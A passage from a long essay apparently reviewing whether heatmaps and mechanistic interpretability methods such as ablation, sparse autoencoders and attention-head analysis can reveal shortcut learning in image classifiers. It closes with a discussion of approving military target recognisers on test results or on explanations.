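All of the networks' heatmaps highlighted the watermark, and those of the networks trained without watermarks highlighted it most. The same area scored close to 1 when the picture had no watermark. The watermark's presence in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in scores. Whether the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, or had been trained with it equally often on both animals, explained 2% to 3%. The Laplacian, the edge filter that the Philco engineers used on their tank photographs, gave the watermark a score of 1.79 without any network.

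Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mostly reflect what stands out in the picture. To test whether edges or brightness mattered, they reversed the brightness code so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures still contained the same information, and the networks performed as well as before. But Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. LRP-αβ and a fifth method, deconvolution, still gave it more. The formula for integrated gradients suggests why the code matters. It multiplies by the distance from the reference picture. If the reference is all zeros, pixels with the value zero get no importance, whatever the network does with them, and these pixels are black in one code and white in the other.

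In a second experiment, with animals and vehicles, the cue was the brightness of the whole picture. Networks that had learned this cue fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the label. With four of the five methods, the importance of brightness again varied with the brightness of the test picture, and how the network had been trained made no notable difference.

A heatmap that highlights a watermark may be accurate even if the network hasn't learned a shortcut. The map should show which pixels affected this particular answer, and a watermark may well throw off a network that has never seen one. Such networks did slip from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had the watermark. A network can also use the watermark for a good reason. If a pixel's value is the brightness of the fur plus that of the watermark, the network can recover the fur by working out the watermark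 from neighbouring pixels and subtracting it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and the network would do worse without it. These explanations may account for part of the result, but they don't help a developer find shortcuts, because a confusing watermark, a suppressor and a shortcut look alike on the map.

Clark and colleagues tested only one fairly small type of network, with each method's default settings. They also took absolute values, which discards whether a pixel counted for or against an answer. LRP-αβ did separate the first two kinds of network slightly (2.11 against 1.77), but a developer would see the value for only one network and have nothing to compare it with.

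### What is left of the horse example

The horse classifier did rely on the copyright tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues showed by removing the tag and by pasting it onto a picture of a car. The newer study doesn't contradict this, but it does undermine the usual conclusion that the heatmap revealed what the classifier had learned. The tag was a sharp, pale mark, much like the watermark on the cat and dog photographs, so LRP might well have highlighted it even for a classifier that ignored it.

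Sorting the heatmaps into groups doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. If a tag lights up wherever it appears, the maps of tagged pictures will resemble one another and form a group, whether or not the classifier uses the tag. Clark and colleagues didn't run the sorting procedure, but they extracted the main pattern of variation among the maps of watermarked pictures, and the watermark was visible in it for all three kinds of network.

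If heatmaps often mark a tag that the network doesn't rely on, a marked tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. Suppose, for illustration, that one network in five relies on a tag, and that a heatmap marks the tag for 95% of the networks that rely on it and 85% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 networks, the heatmap would mark the tag for 190 that rely on it and 680 that don't, so a marked tag raises the chance of a shortcut only from 20% to 22%. Now suppose that swapping the tag changes the answers of 90% of the networks that rely on it and 5% of the others. A changed answer then raises the chance from 20% to 82%.

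The same reasoning applies to heatmaps that look right. A heatmap may mark a tumour because the tumour is the brightest thing in the picture. Clark and colleagues suggest that some well-known medical successes need to be re-examined for this reason.

### Using a heatmap on a suspected cue

A heatmap can still help a developer choose what to test, for example by repeatedly marking the same corner. DeGrave and colleagues used their heatmaps of COVID-19 X-rays this way before they swapped the side tokens. Harmless marked areas matter less at this stage, since the next test will rule them out. The cues that the heatmap misses are a bigger worry, and they are likely to include a blurred background or a slight change of colour.

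To check whether a network relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise using a picture that contains the cue and making the map for the class that the cue points to. For example, to check whether a network takes a hospital tag as a sign of pre-puberty, a developer should make the map for "pre-puberty" on an X-ray that has the tag. A map of an X-ray without the tag will probably look normal, and so may a map for a different class.

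Another precaution, given the cats and dogs example, is to run a plain edge filter on the same picture. If its output looks like the heatmap, the heatmap provides little information about the network. If the training data allows it, the developer can also train a second network on pictures in which the cue is equally common in every class, and compare the two networks' heatmaps. But a developer who can do this already knows the cue well enough to test for it directly.

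### Repairing a network with heatmaps

Some researchers also use heatmaps to repair networks. Many repair methods need a record of which pictures contain the cue. Grouping the heatmaps can provide one, since a person who recognises a group as "watermark" can label all its pictures at once. Delzer and Bender tested four such methods in 2026, using both true records and records from grouped heatmaps.

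One of the better methods, RR-ClArC, uses these records to find the cue inside the network. Each picture produces a list of numbers in one of the network's layers. Within one class, the method compares the lists for pictures with and without the cue to get a direction that represents the cue. It then continues training with a penalty whenever a small step in that direction would change the answer. An older, related method, P-ClArC, instead removes that direction from every picture's list, so the later layers can no longer use it. This can damage the network if the direction also carries useful information.

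Most of Delzer and Bender's datasets had only 1,000 pictures, and the groups in which the cue contradicted the label had eight training pictures each. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and cue for the five datasets where grouping the heatmaps gave usable records. The last column gives results for Bender and colleagues' earlier repair, which uses generated counterexamples and needs no records.

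| Dataset and cue | Before repair | RR-ClArC, true records | RR-ClArC, heatmap records | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (strong link) | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, background brightness (weaker link) | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Tissue slides, colour cast | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
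| Rat follicles, size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

With records from heatmaps, RR-ClArC worked well on the artificial squares, helped a little with the smiling faces, did almost nothing for the tissue slides and made the follicle network worse. The rise from 79.6% to 86.8% in the first row doesn't mean heatmap records are better than true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to their small validation sets, which had only two pictures for each conflicting group.

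In the other four of the nine datasets, grouping the heatmaps produced no usable records. Two of these used a person's sex as the cue for blond hair. A face has many small signs of sex, such as a beard or make-up, and the heatmaps did not fall into clear groups.

Even the five successes took a lot of searching. Delzer and Bender tried different network layers, ways of shrinking the maps and grouping programs, and they already knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who did not know about the cue could have found the same groups.

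## Does tracing a network's internal computation reveal shortcuts?

The repair methods that Delzer and Bender tested change the inside of a network, but only after someone has recorded which pictures contain the cue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start with the network. They study the numbers it computes between the picture and the answer, and try to work out what those numbers represent and how they produce the answer. This could reveal that some of the numbers represent grass, even if nobody had suspected grass beforehand.

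In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that current interpretability methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### What the explanation has to contain

A heatmap of a cow in a field might mark the grass. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the part of the network involved and describe its effect, for example that one unit responds to grass and raises the score for "cow". It should also predict what happens with new pictures. The unit should be active on a picture of an empty golf course, and the score for "cow" should be higher there than on an empty beach. Switching the unit off should lower the score for cows on grass but change it little for cows on sand. If a prediction fails, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

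Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate a network. They find that many don't meet this standard. Changing one internal component often affects several behaviours, or affects similar inputs differently. Several components can also each seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

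### Switching a component off or swapping its value

Suppose a tiny network that distinguishes cows from camels ends in two units. The shape unit is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and the grass unit is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The network computes 2 × shape + 3 × grass and answers "cow" if the result is above 2.5.

Ablation means replacing a component's value with one that doesn't depend on the particular picture, then running the rest of the network as usual. The simplest replacement is zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over many pictures, which is 0.5 for the grass unit if half the pictures show grass.

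| Picture | Normal | Grass unit set to zero | Grass unit set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 5, "cow" | 2, "camel" | 3.5, "cow" |
| Cow on sand | 2, "camel" | 2, "camel" | 3.5, "cow" |
| Camel on grass | 3, "cow" | 0, "camel" | 1.5, "camel" |
| Camel on sand | 0, "camel" | 0, "camel" | 1.5, "camel" |

Setting the grass unit to zero makes the network call every picture a camel, because its threshold is set for the unit's usual contribution. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might miss this and conclude that the unit doesn't matter, since the network is right on two of the four pictures both before and after the change. Replacing the unit's value with its average removes the information about the background but keeps the usual contribution, so the threshold still works and all four answers are correct.

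Activation patching copies values from the network's run on one picture into its run on another. A researcher runs the network on a cow on grass, stores the value of the grass unit, and inserts it while the network processes a cow on sand. The score rises from 2 to 5 and the answer changes to "cow". Doing the same with the shape unit changes nothing, because both pictures show a cow. The grass unit therefore accounts for the whole difference between the answers. Patching uses only values that the network produces itself. However, the researcher needs two pictures that differ in the relevant way, and so needs some idea of what to vary.

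In a larger network, several units may carry the same information, so switching off one of them may not change the output, just as replacing one of two cues on an X-ray may not.

### Splitting a network's numbers into features

A single unit in a real network often responds to several unrelated patterns. A widely held explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have units. Under this hypothesis, each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed combination of values across many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to recover these directions. It rewrites the units' values as a longer list of feature values, most of which are zero for any given picture.

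Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to a network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families. The last stage of this network divides a picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell with 768 numbers. The sparse autoencoder works as follows:

1. An encoder multiplies the 768 numbers by learned weights, adds constants and turns negative results into zero. This gives 8,192 feature values.
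2. A decoder tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers from the feature values.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the rebuilding error plus 0.01 times the average size of the feature values. The second term pushes most feature values towards zero.
4. A person looks at the picture cells where a feature has its highest values and gives the feature a name.

Suppose a network has only two units, both with the value 4, and the autoencoder has learned three features. Feature A adds 1 to the first unit, B adds 1 to the second, and G adds 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. The autoencoder could describe the picture as 4 of A and 4 of B, a total of 8, or as 5 of G and 1 of A, a total of 6. The penalty on size favours the second description because its total is smaller. If G is high only in pictures with grass, a person will call it "grass". Switching G off leaves the units with the values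 1 and 0, and the rest of the network then computes from those values.

### Aircraft parts that look important

Sharma's network classified 92.2% of its test pictures correctly, and the autoencoder's reconstructions captured 99.8% of the variation in the original numbers. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to correspond to visible things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, but none matched a single aircraft part cleanly. The landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and its 50 strongest examples were all Boeing 737s.

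For each feature, Sharma took the 50 picture cells where it was strongest and blurred the surrounding block of up to 3 by 3 cells. This changed the network's answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for blurring a random block in the same pictures. Switching the feature off inside the network, across the whole picture, never changed the answer. The score for the correct aircraft fell by an average of 4.5 after blurring and 0.1 after switching the feature off.

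The features pointed to important areas of the pictures, but none was essential to the answer. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over many features. A 3 by 3 block can also cover almost a fifth of the picture, so blurring it may remove much more than the named part.

The study did not look for a shortcut and was unlikely to find one. Sharma cropped each photograph to the aircraft, which removed most of the background, and then chose features because they looked like aircraft parts. A shortcut would more likely appear among features that looked like something else, such as an airline's paint scheme. The study also did not test whether switching off a feature helped on photographs from another source.

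### Removing the background from CLIP

Another approach divides a network into the parts its designers built. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. A head gives each patch a weight and collects information from the patches in proportion to those weights. The network adds the outputs of the heads and other parts, so researchers can split its final description of the picture into the contributions of these parts.

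Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, traced the internal computation of three versions of CLIP. They replaced the direct contributions of every component except the attention heads with their averages (mean ablation), and accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 1 to 3 points. Most of the direct contribution came from the heads in the last four layers.

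Because CLIP can compare pictures with sentences, the researchers could describe each head using sentences from a large pool written by ChatGPT. For each head, a program picked the sentence that accounted for the most variation in the head's output across many pictures, subtracted that variation, and repeated this on what remained. One head's top sentences described a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so the researchers labelled it "shapes". Another head, labelled "locations", had sentences about park greenery, home interiors and subway stations.

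They then removed the heads associated with the background and tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 48% to 73%. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of an internal change that improves results when the background conflicts with the label.

However, the researchers already knew which cue they wanted to remove when they read the labels, so they did not discover the shortcut this way. The method can also describe a head only with sentences from the pool, so if the pool had not included a sentence about bubbles in alcohol, a head that responded to them would have received some other label. The analysis also leaves out a head's indirect effects, which pass through later layers. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) sorts heads into those that represent the bird and those that represent the background, but it also uses Waterbirds,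 where the cue is already known.

### A head that attends to the corner of X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, make a stronger claim, that "Mechanistic auditing finds what behavioural testing cannot." They ran 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. One of the network's 144 attention heads, the tenth in layer 8, put 34.6% of its attention on one of the 196 patches, which contained writing in the corner of an X-ray. No other head put more than 12.4% on one patch.

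In 123 of the 200 X-rays (62%), the head's average attention was more than twice as high in the top left corner as in the centre, where the lungs are. The same was true for 79% of 200 X-rays from the NIH, and two other vision transformers had similar heads.

To test whether the writing caused this, they filled the corner with texture copied from its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 X-rays where the head had favoured the corner, but hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to writing in the corner.

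The researchers then switched the head off in two vision transformers that other developers had trained to diagnose X-rays, and counted how many diagnoses changed. In the first model, they switched off two other heads along with it.

| What they switched off | Diagnoses changed, head had favoured the corner | Diagnoses changed, other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| One head, first classifier | 4.9% | 5.2% |
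| One head, second classifier | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Three heads, first classifier | 9.8% | 11.7% |

If the classifiers had relied on the writing through these heads, switching the heads off should have changed more diagnoses in the first column, but the differences were well within chance. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other components also carry the information about the writing, so the shortcut is present but no check of the output can detect it.

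A simpler explanation is that the writing has little influence on the diagnosis. The researchers say the result for three heads rules this out, but they would get the same result if the classifier ignored the writing. The two additional heads are also weak candidates. The researchers picked them because their attention was concentrated, but neither put more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch, and the paper reports no corner measurements for them.

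The researchers also trained the original network further on 200 X-rays, and the head kept favouring the corner in 98.4% of the affected images. They take this to mean that training reinforces the shortcut, but training is unlikely to change a head that hardly affects the answer.

An attention weight shows what a head collects, but later layers may not use it. The researchers had already made copies of the X-rays without the writing, so they could have run the diagnostic classifiers on these copies and counted how many diagnoses changed. They report only how the head's attention moved. The paper therefore shows that a component responds to a possible shortcut, but not that the classifiers rely on it. It also includes no test on X-rays from a different hospital, so it is unknown whether switching the head off would help there.

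The cue was also already suspected. The paper begins with the hospital marks that Zech, DeGrave and their colleagues had reported, and its measure of attention to the corner was designed around such marks. The search for heads with unusually concentrated attention is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to specify where the cue is, but it would miss a cue that fills the picture, such as brightness.

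### Searching without a suspect

Two other methods trace circuits, the chains through which features inside a vision transformer affect one another and the network's output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested one of them on seven ImageNet classes for which earlier work had reported a shortcut. For each class, the expected features appeared among the method's top three circuits. Switching off the shortcut feature made the network better at distinguishing pictures that contained only the cue from pictures of the real object, with little loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The features were checked against the earlier reports, so the result shows that the method can recover known shortcuts.

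*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) claims to find shortcuts automatically, without anyone inspecting the features. It uses the strength of the connections in a circuit to estimate how much the network relies on a feature, and counts how often the feature is active together with the class. The combination determines the verdict:

| | Often appears with the class | Rarely appears with the class |
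|---|---|---|
| Network relies on it | Causal | Spurious |
| Network doesn't rely on it | Non-discriminative | – |

The paper shows results for two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds. In the cow and camel collection, grass often appears with cows and the network relies on it, so the method would count grass as "causal". The paper's definition refers to an "unbiased environment", in which cows would appear on beaches as often as in fields. But someone who could assemble such a collection would already know that the background was the problem, or would have pictures varied enough to reveal it in an ordinary test. The method should do better with a cue that is strong but rare, such as a copyright tag on a small share of the horse pictures.

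### When the features are not the network's own

These searches depend on the features being real parts of the network's computation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the true features of artificial data, where those features are known. The researchers packed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four rebuilt the numbers fairly well, capturing 71% of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

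Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. This suggests that an autoencoder is more likely to find a common shortcut, such as the grass behind most of the cows, than a rare one, such as a tag on one picture in a thousand.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on two language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. If the standard scores measure whether an autoencoder has found meaningful features, these handicapped versions should do much worse. They did almost as well:

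| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the original numbers | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How easily the features can be described | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one behaviour without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one of the three handicapped versions, training could turn each random direction by up to 37° from its starting point, which in thousands of dimensions is enough to bring it much closer to a real feature. The experiment still shows that good scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. It doesn't show that the features are useless, and it didn't test image classifiers.

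A feature can also match a concept almost perfectly but have no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small artificial network that represented 22 known features, trained autoencoders on it, and looked for the autoencoder feature whose direction best matched each known one. A good autoencoder matched all 22, but 2 of the matches were never active when the known feature was present, so switching them off did nothing. In both cases, the network had stored two known features along the same line with opposite signs, and the autoencoder had learned a single direction that became active for only one of them.

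A deliberately poor autoencoder matched 18 features, of which 3 were inert in this way. The abstract reports that "up to 77%" of the features that pass the usual standard for a match are inert, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 pairs, including pairs that failed the standard. In a published autoencoder of GPT-2, a small language model, Bal looked for 83 concepts and found good matches for 7, of which 1 was inert. So an auditor looking for a named cue may more often find no match than an inert one.

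Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined how researchers choose features. The usual way is to rank them by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour. In one example, a language model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. Predictions based on the gradient gave the right direction of change for 91% to 97% of the features whose removal had an effect. Predictions based on how features vary together with the output were right only 17% to 35% of the time.

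They also prove that, in general, watching which features are active cannot determine what changing them will do. For example, a feature that is active whenever an image shows a wolf in snow may have no part in producing the answer "wolf".

### Hidden rules and ten examples

If internal methods have an advantage over tests, it should appear when an auditor has to find out what a model does without knowing where to look. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in this situation, using 720 copies of a small language model, each trained to answer yes or no by a hidden rule. Every question listed ten pieces of information, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the rule used between one and four of them.

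The auditor, itself a language model, saw the copy's answers to ten questions and had to predict its answers to 90 more. In some runs it also received the output of one interpretability method. The researchers had trained some copies to explain their answers truthfully, some to explain them falsely, and some to give no explanation. The table shows the auditor's accuracy.

| What the auditor received besides the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
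|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a copy explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, the gradient methods added 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. The gradient methods helped more with identifying what information the rule used, the task closest to finding a shortcut. In the runs without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4% on this task, compared with 61.6% for the ten answers alone, on a scale that rewards naming the right items and penalises wrong ones. Zhong and colleagues found that the other methods mostly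 reflected which items appeared in the question, whether or not the rule used them.

Gradients probably worked better here than they do in heatmaps because each question had ten labelled parts, none as conspicuous as a watermark on a photograph.

The contest also put testing at a disadvantage because the ten questions were random and the auditor couldn't choose them. An auditor who could choose the questions might set every item to one extreme, then switch one item at a time to the other. If the rule used a single item, only one of those ten changes would flip the answer, so eleven questions would identify it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that real audits allow this kind of follow-up. They also note that the rules were artificial and the model small, but they find it worrying that most internal methods failed even in such a simple setting.

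### Interventions are tests

None of these studies found an unsuspected shortcut in an image classifier and then confirmed that the classifier relied on it. The CLIP study removed a known cue, the study of seven ImageNet classes recovered cues that had already been reported, the X-ray study found no effect on the diagnosis, and the aircraft study did not look for shortcuts. The automatic method comes closest, but its results depend on having pictures that are free of the bias. Benchmarks have the same limitation. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a language-model benchmark in which a classifier has to predict a person's profession from data where profession and gender are correlated. The evaluation switches off the features that represent gender, so it assumes that someone has already identified gender as the problem.

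A convincing demonstration would need three teams. The first would know about a shortcut in a network or plant one. The second would look for it with access to the network's internals and its ordinary training pictures. The third would look for it with the same pictures, but could only test the network. Pando resembles this design, but no comparable contest among these studies uses photographs or scans.

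Even where internal methods succeed, the proof comes from an intervention. Switching off a head to see how the answer changes follows the same logic as swapping a background. Because the change is made inside the network instead of in the picture, a researcher doesn't have to paste a bird onto a lake and worry about rough edges, and a successful change also repairs the network. But a value that the network never normally produces can disrupt it, as zero did in the cow example and black squares did in radar images.

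Measuring the benefit of an internal change also requires suitable test images. The rise from 48% to 73% appeared because Waterbirds includes birds on mismatched backgrounds. On a test set with only matching backgrounds, the same change would probably have lowered accuracy.

Naming a network's components also depends on pictures that separate features that occur together in training. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit that is active for all of them could represent "doctor" or "male", and the data can't be used to tell which. A unit that is active for cows on grass is ambiguous in the same way if every cow in the training data stands on grass. Resolving this takes a controlled test, in which someone shows the network a cow on sand or a field with no cow.

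Even when we are certain what a component responds to, a person still has to decide whether it should influence the answer. Gandelsman and colleagues removed attention heads that respond to the surroundings because the task was to recognise birds. In the same paper, they used a head that responds to location to search for pictures taken in similar places.

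## Should a target recogniser be approved on test results or on an explanation?

Before an army uses a target recogniser, somebody has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. That person has a held-out score, perhaps the results of a field trial, and usually no reliable account of how the network reaches its answers. The case for withholding approval until such an account exists runs like this:

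1. A held-out score cannot separate two rules that give the same answers on the sampled data, even if one of them is a shortcut.
2. War supplies data that nobody sampled, and there the two rules may disagree.
3. The held-out score therefore cannot justify using the recogniser in war.
4. So approval requires an explanation of how the recogniser works.

The cow and camel example makes the claim about held-out scores hard to dispute, and simple arithmetic shows how much unfamiliar data can lower accuracy. Suppose a recogniser is right on 98% of its held-out pictures, but 30% of the pictures it gets in the field are unlike any in that test. It should still be right on 98% of the familiar 70%, but it could get all or none of the rest right, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 68.6% to 98.6%. To guarantee 90% from the score alone, the army would have to know that no more than about 8%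 of the field pictures were unfamiliar, which a held-out test does not measure.

The dispute is over the last step, which follows only if nothing except an explanation can make up for what the held-out score lacks. There may be other ways to do so. Testers can collect new data or try to defeat the recogniser. Developers can build a model whose rule anyone can read. Commanders can limit where they use the recogniser and against which targets.

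An explanation may also leave out something the approver needs. Suppose everyone agrees that a recogniser identifies tanks by their shape, and that it flags 95% of tanks and 5% of other vehicles. If one vehicle in a hundred on a road is a tank, then out of 10,000 vehicles it flags 95 of the 100 tanks and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of the flagged vehicles are tanks. This recogniser takes no shortcut, and the approver could discover the problem only by measuring its error rates and knowing what share of the traffic is tanks.

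### Accuracy, reliability and readable models

Most of the published argument about this step concerns medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. London argues that when our knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and check it. Insisting on explanations could then harm patients, because hospitals would choose a system that is easier to understand over a more accurate one.

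London's argument holds only if somebody has verified the system's accuracy for the task in question. He warns against using a system outside the task on which its developers validated it. Drug trials can meet London's condition fairly well, because they recruit patients much like those who will take the drug, and ailments such as headaches do not adapt to the treatment. Antibiotics are closer to weapons, because bacteria become resistant and hospitals have to keep testing. By London's reasoning, an army may do without an explanation only if it can demonstrate accuracy under the conditions of use, and according to the argument about war, it cannot.

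Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor may trust an output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism and list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: checking the program and comparing its results with reality, analysing whether the results hold up when conditions vary, the program's record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also doubt that making a system transparent would be enough to justify trust, because if a second program explains the first, someone has to ask why the second deserves trust. The heatmaps that marked a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it give this objection some support.

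Earl Conee and Richard Feldman named this difficulty for reliabilism the generality problem in 1998. Any single judgement belongs to many types of process, and some of these are more reliable than others. The radar networks were reliable as recognisers of vehicles on familiar ground but not as recognisers of vehicles in new scenes. Whether the process is reliable depends on which description fits next month's battle, and that is again the question of distribution shift.

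Durán and Jongsma's four sources of evidence also differ in how well they reveal shortcuts. A long record of success is weak evidence if the cue was present throughout, as a drain might be in most X-rays of collapsed lungs. Varying the conditions is most likely to expose a shortcut. They add that a doctor who has good reason to believe an output may still have good reason not to act on it. The same holds for weapons, because the output "tank" can be correct even when the crew is surrendering or a family is sheltering behind the tank.

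Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticise the demand for explanations more directly in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). When a network labels an X-ray as pneumonia, a heatmap may mark part of the lung, but that region contains both useful and useless information, and the map does not show which the network used. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the network used what a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot reassure anyone about a single decision, and that thorough validation, including on outside data, is a more direct way to earn trust.

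They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases. Their objection therefore applies to showing an operator a heatmap, and much less to having engineers spend months examining a network before anyone approves it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects both an opaque model with good scores and an opaque model with an explanation added. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. In one of her examples, a photograph of a husky, the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as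 the one for "transverse flute", so knowing which parts of the image the network used hardly explains its answer.

Her alternative is a model that people can follow from input to output. She gives a list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, for predicting whether someone will be arrested again, and reports that it was about as accurate as a proprietary program that American courts use. She proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well.

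A list of rules suits a table with columns such as age and number of offences, but a radar image has only pixels. Rudin acknowledges that it is harder to say what interpretability means for pictures. Her group built a network that compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. An approver could look through the stored parts of such a recogniser, and a patch of grass among them would be an obvious warning. Less visible cues could still get through, because the network computes similarity from its own internal numbers. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used the slight damage that JPEG compression does to a picture to show that such a network's measure of similarity can differ from what people see. A mark left by a sensor could cause the same problem.

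Rudin's argument is strongest where a readable model is as accurate as the alternatives, because the approver loses no accuracy by choosing it. If the readable recogniser did worse in realistic trials, London's objection would apply again, and in war the extra mistakes might harm civilians.

### An opponent who changes the data

Unlike a hospital that buys a new scanner, an enemy may be trying to confuse the network. Crews hide vehicles under nets and branches, and both sides in Ukraine have put out inflatable decoys. From 2024, Russian crews built large metal shells over some tanks to protect them from drones. The shells on these "turtle tanks" hide the turret and most of the outline, so a recogniser that had correctly learned the shape of the tank could fail on them. Both armies also operate many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so correctly recognising the vehicle type may not be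 enough to tell which side it belongs to.

The terrain, the season, the damage around the vehicle and the height of the sensor also change. The experiments with radar images suggest that a network can lose most of its accuracy when either the scene or the viewing angle changes. The Air Force recogniser that Major General Simpson described failed when its sensor and angle changed together.

An enemy who knows about a shortcut can do more damage than chance. Suppose a recogniser correctly identifies 99% of vehicles on the kind of ground it was trained on and 30% of vehicles elsewhere. If one vehicle in ten is elsewhere, its overall accuracy is 92.1%. If the enemy discovers the pattern and moves every vehicle off the familiar ground, accuracy drops to 30%. The enemy may be able to discover the pattern without access to the network, by watching which vehicles survive.

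Some shortcuts could also endanger civilians. In 2022 Russian units painted a white "Z" on many vehicles. If developers had collected their pictures of enemy vehicles that spring, a network could have scored well by detecting the letter. Crews could then have avoided recognition by painting over it, and a farmer's truck with the same mark could have become a target. There is no evidence that any army built such a recogniser, but the letter was conspicuous, it correlated with the label, and the enemy controlled it.

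Realistic test data is scarce for related reasons. An army rarely has the enemy's newest vehicles to photograph, and it cannot stage a battle to collect labelled pictures. Live trials are slow and expensive, so few are run. If a recogniser makes no mistakes in 50 realistic trials, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Simulation can supply as many pictures as needed, but only of the vehicles, ground and weather its programmers chose to include. A simulated test is a held-out test if the same simulator produced the training pictures.

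In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes senses of "predictable" that people in this debate often confuse. A system is technically predictable if it performs a task as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if its users can anticipate what it will do. A recogniser that errs on exactly 5% of pictures wherever it is used would be technically predictable, but its operator might not know which 5% to expect. Whether people can understand a system is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the person and the time available. Holland Michel thinks the levels of predictability and understandability a system needs depend on its task and setting. In *Known Unknowns* (2021), a later UNIDIR study of data problems in autonomous military systems, he argues that conflict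 will produce conditions for which such systems lack adequate data, and that people cannot foresee all the resulting failures.

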